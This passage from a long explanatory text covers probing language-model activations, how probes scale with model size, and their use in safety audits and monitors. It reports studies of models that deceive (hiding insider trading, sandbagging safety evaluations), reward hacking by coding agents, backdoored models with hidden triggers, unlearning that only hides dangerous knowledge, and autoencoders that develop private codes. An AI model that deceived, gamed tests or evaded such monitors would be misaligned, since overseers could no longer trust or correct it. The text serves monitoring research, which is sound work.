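Probe accuracy doesn't always rise smoothly with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes that decode which items a prompt has linked together. Their accuracy was near chance on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and 0.65–0.71 on those with a billion or more. Accuracy differed little among the larger models, so a power law would describe these results poorly.

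### Wider layers give the probe more inputs

Larger models usually have wider layers, so a probe on a larger model has more numbers to combine. In the earlier example of a concept spread thinly over independent neurons, a probe is right 93% of the time with 896 neurons, the width of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and more than 99.99% of the time with 8,192, the width of the largest. Each neuron carries the same amount of information in both cases.

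| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Labels to halfway, one-token probe | Labels to halfway, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 395 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 127 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 65 | 846 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 63 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 243 |

The one-token probe reads a single layer at the last token, so it has as many weights as the layer has dimensions. Probes on the wider models needed far fewer labels to get halfway from chance to the model's lowest predicted error on the truth task, even though their additional weights let them fit arbitrary labels on more training examples. This suggests that the larger models make the distinction between true and false stand out more.

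Width and parameter count grow together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Wu and Wei predicted the error of a model left out of the fit about as accurately from width as from parameter count over the six tasks, and more accurately from width on truth alone. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so comparing them is a more direct test. On the five tasks other than truth, the all-layer probe needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every target error that it reached on both models. On truth, it needed more labels on the 32B model to reach errors of 0.20 and 0.15, but fewer to reach 0.10. This is some evidence that size helps beyond width, but the all-layer probe also reads more layers in the 32B model (64, versus 48 in the 14B).

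Comparing one model with itself during training is cleaner, because the number of probe inputs stays fixed. The one-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model, so training can make truth much easier to read without extra width. This may be partly because the model learns more facts. A probe can't tell which branch Darnell served in if the model never learned it. Larger models also generally learn more facts, so better accuracy in either comparison may reflect more knowledge rather than a clearer representation of truth.

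Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. The shuffled labels in Li and Kim's study show that each model's probe beats chance, but not how much a wider layer helps a probe with correct labels. An untrained network of each size would be a better baseline. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), which probes whether a model can recall a fact correctly, includes this check for Pythia 1.4B. The untrained network scored no better than random, so the width of a 1.4B model was not enough by itself for that concept. Across trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the gain over random grew steadily. Researchers could also give every probe the same number of inputs, for example by averaging over many random sets of 896 units from each model.

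### Superposition and the benefit of width

Width could also help by reducing interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose this as one reason larger language models predict text better. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder in which some features are much more common than others, and varied weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

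With strong weight decay, the network stored roughly the $m$ most common features, one per dimension, and ignored the rest. Ignoring a feature costs its average squared strength whenever it is active. In their setup that average is 4/3, so the loss is about

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{d} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$, this sum falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and doubling the width removes about 29% of the loss. A different distribution of frequencies gives a different curve.

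When Liu and colleagues instead pushed all the feature directions towards length 1, the network stored nearly every feature, and the errors came from overlap between the directions. In a network of width $m$, the square of a typical overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, though the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the others.

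To compare this with real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the rows of the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores as the feature directions. In four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the models' loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the inherent unpredictability of text. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that does depend on size. They also inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are close to the 1 that the toy network predicts for features stored with overlap.

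The agreement is suggestive, but the overlaps are weak evidence about what training does, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The wider models were also deeper, and the analysis covers only the output matrix. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other layers must also contribute to the loss, and suggest that this contribution may fall at a similar rate. They have not solved the toy model mathematically, so the rule for how its exponent depends on feature frequencies is based on observation.

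According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the power law to break down once a model is as wide as its vocabulary, since every token could then have its own dimension. This prediction depends on treating tokens as the features. A model that also represents concepts such as "French" or "about cooking" could still have too few dimensions at that width to give each feature its own.

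The $\sqrt{k/m}$ estimate of interference for a probe implies that going from 896 to 8,192 dimensions divides the interference by about three, if the number of active features stays the same. If interference were normally distributed and the only source of error, an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model would fall to about 0.003 on the largest. The measured error on the largest model was 0.056. Larger models may have more features active at once, or most of the remaining errors may have causes other than overlap, such as the model not having learned the relevant fact.

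### How many neurons a probe needs

Gurnee and colleagues measured how the number of neurons needed to read a concept changed across seven Pythia models. For each concept, they lowered the number of neurons $q$ available to a sparse probe from 256 to 1 and recorded the best F1 score in any layer. On average, the larger models represented concepts more sparsely, in that probes limited to a few neurons scored better.

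The average combines several different patterns. Programming languages and facts about people could be read from fewer neurons in larger models. Results for parts of speech and word pairs such as "social security" hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. The first is the quantization hypothesis, according to which networks learn features in order of how much each reduces the loss, so larger networks learn more of the rare ones. Small models would have neurons for parts of speech, while some facts and contexts would get a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The second cause is splitting, as with the car neurons in Cammarata's image networks. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model might have separate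 neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the large model. An investigator can check for this by running separate probes for the narrower concepts.

Larger models also have more neurons to search. Pythia 70M has 12,288 and Pythia 6.9B has 524,288, so the search for the best single neuron covers 43 times as many. A larger pool is more likely to contain a neuron for some other property that correlates with the concept throughout the dataset, and testing on held-out text doesn't rule this out. Repeating the search on random samples of 12,288 neurons from the larger model would show how much the pool size matters.

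A sparse probe doesn't measure how many neurons redundantly carry a concept, so the trend toward sparser probes is also compatible with more neurons carrying each concept as models grow. All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so other families might show a different mixture of patterns.

### How many neurons the model needs

The November 2026 study by inneratom-ai extended a test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test keeps only the most active neurons on each token. The study measured the smallest share of neurons each model could keep without its loss rising by more than 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues had reported.

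In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The two results fit together because the total number of neurons grew so much:

$$\frac{14{,}000}{0.379} \approx 37{,}000, \qquad \frac{286{,}000}{0.215} \approx 1{,}330{,}000.$$

The larger model has 36 times as many neurons and needs 0.57 times as large a share of them per token, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons per token.

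The share fell and the number rose in all four dense families. Their size ranges differ greatly, so the last column gives the average rise in the number per doubling of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
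| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

Much of the difference between the 20-fold rise in Gemma 3 and the 1.4-fold rise in Granite comes from the range of model sizes in each family, but the families still differ after adjusting for this.

The 2.9% limit is also stricter for better models. It allows the loss to rise by 0.087 in a small model with a loss of 3, but by only 0.058 in a large model with a loss of 2. A fixed absolute limit might therefore give a smaller increase in the number of neurons. The share may be falling because some neurons do very little. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some early layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Such neurons lower the share without making the active ones any easier to interpret.

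None of this measures how many neurons carry one concept. The 286,000 neurons do everything the model needs for a token, including grammar, topic, facts and formatting, and the set changes from one token to the next. A 20-fold rise in the count could come from the larger model using 20 times as many features per token, each still with its own neuron, or from it using the same features and spreading each over 20 times as many neurons. The first would leave each concept as easy to locate as before, but the second would make it much harder. The count also adds up all the layers, so a deeper model can need more neurons even if each layer needs the same number. In a comparison of two mixture-of-experts Granite models, most of the increase came from the larger one's extra layers.

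### Removing one neuron

The clearest evidence that single neurons matter less in larger models comes from Gurnee and colleagues' ablations of French context neurons. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B.

The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. This is about what we would expect if the number of neurons contributing to French grew in proportion to model size and each contributed equally. But two models are too few to establish this rule, and other explanations are possible. Later layers may compensate more in the larger model, as in the Hydra effect. The neuron selected by the probe may detect French very accurately but have little influence on the output. The larger model may also have more ways to infer the language from earlier words through attention.

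The result was even weaker for facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by those properties. They suggest that the neuron may only respond to a fact the model computed earlier, or that other neurons may carry the same information.

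Removing groups of neurons would help separate these explanations. An investigator could rank the French neurons in each model on one set of texts, remove the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and find how many must be removed to raise the loss on new French texts by 8%. If the number were about 40 in Pythia 6.9B, equal sharing would be a good explanation. If it were in the thousands, compensation or other sources of the same information would be more likely. Removing equally active neurons chosen at random would show how much of the damage is specific to French.

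The same care applies to erasing directions, since one direction is 1/512 of the residual stream in Pythia 70M and 1/4,096 in Pythia 6.9B. Removing a random direction should therefore do less damage in the larger model, so each model needs its own random control. A fixed cut-off for effect size is misleading for the same reason. For example, a cut-off that counts a neuron as important only if removing it raises the loss by at least 1% would include the French neuron in the smallest model but exclude the one in the largest.

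## Probes in audits and monitoring

An auditor checking a language model for safety problems may start with a fixed list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) and knowledge of cyberattacks. The auditor probes the model's activations for each concept and might want to report whether they contain it and, if so, whether the model uses it. If the developer then runs the same probes on every conversation, they become a monitor.

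Reading the model's text is a simpler way to look for problems, but it may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic wants monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, for example when it tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. These are good reasons to build activation monitors, but they don't show that the monitors work.

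### One dataset for many models

To build a probe for an audit, the auditor writes a definition of the concept and collects positive examples and near misses, which resemble the positives but don't fit the definition. The auditor then trains the probe, tests it on kinds of text not in the training data, and sets a threshold using its scores on ordinary traffic.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, worked through the early steps for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template they used, they had GPT-4o write two texts with the template's structure, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. One ambition pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o then labelled every text using a separate prompt,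 which they had refined until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They kept only the pairs whose two labels differed.

The finished datasets contain between 8,296 and 15,350 examples. A probe's weights work for only one layer of one model, but the labelled texts can be used to train new probes on any model whose activations are available. Abdelwahab and colleagues used the same four datasets to train probes on seven models from three families. At layer 15, the ambition probe was 91% accurate on Llama-3-8B and 89% on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

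Much of this accuracy may come from vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer scored 87% for ambition, even though that average ignores word order. The pairs match in structure but not in wording, so a probe could do well by recognising words like "aim" and "reach". Sentences that use these words without expressing ambition, such as "the plan aims to reduce flooding", would test for this. Randomising the training labels lowered accuracy to about 50%, but it would also do so for a probe that only detected vocabulary.

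In another control, they compressed the 4,096 activations to 40 numbers using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A probe on those 40 numbers was still 78% accurate at layer 15 and 84% at the last layer, so a small probe can detect ambition. This doesn't show that ambition is located in 40 units, because each component is a weighted sum of all 4,096 activations.

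The same probes could also follow a concept through a longer text. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each for every concept. Only the two sentences that joined the paragraphs expressed the concept. Averaged over the stories, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, because two sentences hardly change the average over a long story.

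An average over 50 stories can hide many errors in individual ones. If the probe misjudged 9% of sentences of each kind, it would raise about 2.7 false alarms on the 30 ordinary sentences in a typical story and correctly detect about 1.8 of the other two. A language model wrote the stories, and Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that the probe's test accuracy may not carry over to truly new kinds of text.

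### False alarms when the concept is rare

The problem is much worse for concepts that are rarer than ambition is in these stories. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of inputs contain the concept, and the monitor flags a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest. The share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a concept occurs in one input in 10,000, only about 1% of the alerts from a monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will be correct. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 inputs that don't contain the concept.

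Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the two averages of this monitor are 4.65 standard deviations apart, and the trade-off per million inputs is as follows:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts (of 100) | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
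| 0.1% | 1,000 | 94 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 65 | 87% |

Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the auditor has to measure these low rates directly. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ ordinary inputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs without a false alarm, but the ambition test set has only about 1,200 negative examples. The labels also have to be very accurate, because if 1% of the supposed negatives contain the concept, a perfect monitor will seem to have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

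The usual cut-off of 0.5 makes little sense for a rare concept. A well-calibrated probe trained on balanced classes gives a score of 0.5 when the evidence favours neither class. If only one input in 10,000 contains the concept where the probe is used, an input that scores 0.5 has a one in 10,000 chance of containing it. An input would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance.

Monitoring more concepts creates more false alarms. With 50 independent probes that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, 39% of ordinary inputs will trigger at least one. Checking every token also adds false alarms. If the monitor flags a response whenever any of its 1,000 tokens crosses the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token becomes nearly 10% per response, assuming errors are independent. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, which would make the real rate lower, so the auditor should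 measure it on whole conversations.

A common remedy is to send flagged inputs to a slower and more accurate classifier. Suppose the second classifier also has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 98 true and 100 false alerts remain, so about half are true. But if it repeats the first monitor's mistake on a fifth of the false alarms, about 2,000 false alerts remain and fewer than 5% of all alerts are true.

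### Deception, misuse and reward hacking

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on realistic deception, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

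This transfer is impressive, but the rates are roughly those in the example above, where 99% of alerts were false. The 1% false-alarm rate is for chat that has nothing to do with deception, and a probe might raise more false alarms on a crime novel or a discussion of fraud. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Two large laboratories have described probes built for use in their products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect cyberattack requests. Existing designs transferred poorly from short inputs to long ones, and good transfer required both a better way of combining tokens and more varied training data. They found that pairing a probe with a language-model classifier gave high accuracy with little computation.

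Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The full system, which includes linear probes, refused 0.05% of production traffic, 20 times lower than a 1% false-alarm rate. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five refusals would still be mistakes.

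Reward hacking is far more common, at least in tests of coding agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of runs for three leading open models on three benchmarks. The researchers took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples as a direction and used it to look for reward hacking in these much longer tasks. They report that their probes transfer well beyond the training data and catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning.

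They also looked for the internet texts that activate the direction most strongly, and found passages about gaming a speed test and about a machine-learning system that cheated. This supports their interpretation, although top examples from one collection can mislead. Their definition of hacking includes noticing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so it would be useful to test the probes on agents that notice an evaluation but solve the task honestly. The high rate of hacking also makes monitoring much easier than it would be for a rare behaviour. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a monitor flags 99% of those runs and 1% of the others, then 99% of its alerts are correct.

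A probe that detects a behaviour may still be useless for stopping it. A 2024 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that simple probes could detect when models with hidden backdoors were about to behave dangerously. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, built a probe direction from the same six questions as that study and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 other models with it, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

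This is weak evidence that the models don't use the information the probe detects, because a probe's direction often differs from the feature's direction and other parts of the model may compensate. But it does mean that auditors shouldn't treat a probe's success at detection as proof that they have found the mechanism.

### Neurons as detectors without labels

All of these probes need labelled examples, which an auditor may not have for an unfamiliar concept. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap instead had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by their top-activating passages, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the activations steered the models about as well as trained methods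 did.

Neurons are particularly convenient for comparing a finetuned model with the original, because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses neurons whose functions formed during the original training. In their audits, the neurons that changed gave clues to behaviours the model's developer had not mentioned.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives figures for a blind test on 68 finetuned models. Fifty-eight had hidden behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and ten had none. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools.

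| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main directions changed by finetuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings therefore added 14 percentage points, and the steering tool added the rest of the improvement over outputs alone. One of the 58 models talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

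The mix of models strongly favoured the method, since 85% of them had something to find. In practice, an auditor may examine mostly clean models, where false positives matter much more. The method also needs the original model for comparison, and it might miss a hidden behaviour that the original already had.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They usually check the result with a benchmark, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge instead of removing it.

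According to 新智元, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the result of random guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

Interventions supported this result. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought some suppressed answers back to first place. Two of the unlearning methods shifted the model's activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers that ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. With four other methods, the answer seemed to form partway through the network and disappear near the output, so a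 probe's results could vary greatly by layer.

The probability test may overstate how much knowledge the models retain, because the wording of an answer can lead even a model that never learned the subject to assign it a high probability. Testing such a model would provide a baseline. But the results of the interventions are harder to explain by wording, and an earlier study also suggests that unlearned models retain knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have inferred from the first set, recovered to 88% of its original level.

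Unlearning of this kind may still stop a model from giving dangerous answers to ordinary users, but it doesn't justify claiming that the knowledge is absent, particularly for an open model that anyone can retrain.

### Explanations without a fixed list

A probe can find only the concepts an auditor chose to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation $h$ into text, and the second turns that text back into an activation $\hat h$. Both are trained to make $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ small.

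This method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user might really be a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. An auditor listing concepts in advance probably wouldn't have included "the user's first language is secretly Russian".

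The explanations also mentioned that the model might be under evaluation, even when the model's output did not. Nobody can check this directly, but such mentions were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. As another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation of a half-finished poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout. They converted both versions back to activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model's rhyme changed to match.

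However, the explanations often contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. In a synthetic setting with known facts, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the two models consistently developed private codes, using false statements that the second model needed for the reconstruction.

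NLAs can also leave things out. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Omitting a rare concept would barely affect the reconstruction, even if a probe could detect that concept almost perfectly.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this problem in Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to guess facts about a text, such as when it was written. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the explanations revealed knowledge that the model couldn't easily report. But with longer training, the explanations became less informative about the historical period, even as the reconstructions improved. Rewarding true statements briefly at the end of training reduced the number of false ones, but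 doing so throughout training made the explanations vague.

An NLA also takes far more computation than a probe. A linear probe on 4,096 activations needs only 4,096 multiplications, while an NLA has to write a paragraph with a full-sized language model. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of several tokens and explaining the average. Averaging more tokens, up to the length of the invented passage, helped detect invented information that ran over many tokens. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that was mainly readable at one position, for the same reason that the running average failed in the ambition stories.

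NLA explanations and probes work well together. An auditor can read NLA explanations of a small sample of conversations, pick out a recurring suspicion, and check it by other means. If the suspicion is confirmed, the auditor can define it as a fixed concept, collect labelled examples, and train a probe that takes little enough compute to run on every conversation.

### Present, absent or not used

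A claim that a concept is present should be no broader than the test that supports it. "A probe on layer 15 detects ambition in short fictional passages" is much easier to check than "the model understands ambition".

A low score alone can't show that a concept is absent, since the signal may be below the detectability threshold or, with an SAE latent, lost to absorption. The auditor can estimate how often the procedure misses a concept by running it on models known to contain the concept. AuditBench, released on the Alignment Science Blog in March 2026, provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for this kind of test.

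Suppose 20% of similar models have a certain hidden behaviour, and the procedure wrongly reports it in 5% of clean models. If the procedure finds the behaviour in 90% of the models that have it, a negative result lowers the probability from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%.$$

If it finds 30% of such cases, the same negative result lowers the probability only to 16%. These numbers may be too optimistic for behaviours that arise naturally, since implanted behaviours could be easier to find.

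To claim that a model doesn't use a concept, the auditor needs interventions that cover the situations where the concept might matter. In the model that talks about Israeli food in 2027, an intervention on prompts from 2026 could have no effect even if it removed the whole mechanism. It also helps to show that the same intervention changes behaviour in another model known to use the concept.

Descriptions of activations cannot yet replace interventions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA explanations could be used to detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design made much difference. They cite another study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

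All three claims apply to one version of a model. Further training can change how the model stores a concept. For each new version, the auditor should therefore retest every probe on fresh activations from the same labelled texts and measure the false-alarm rate again on current traffic.
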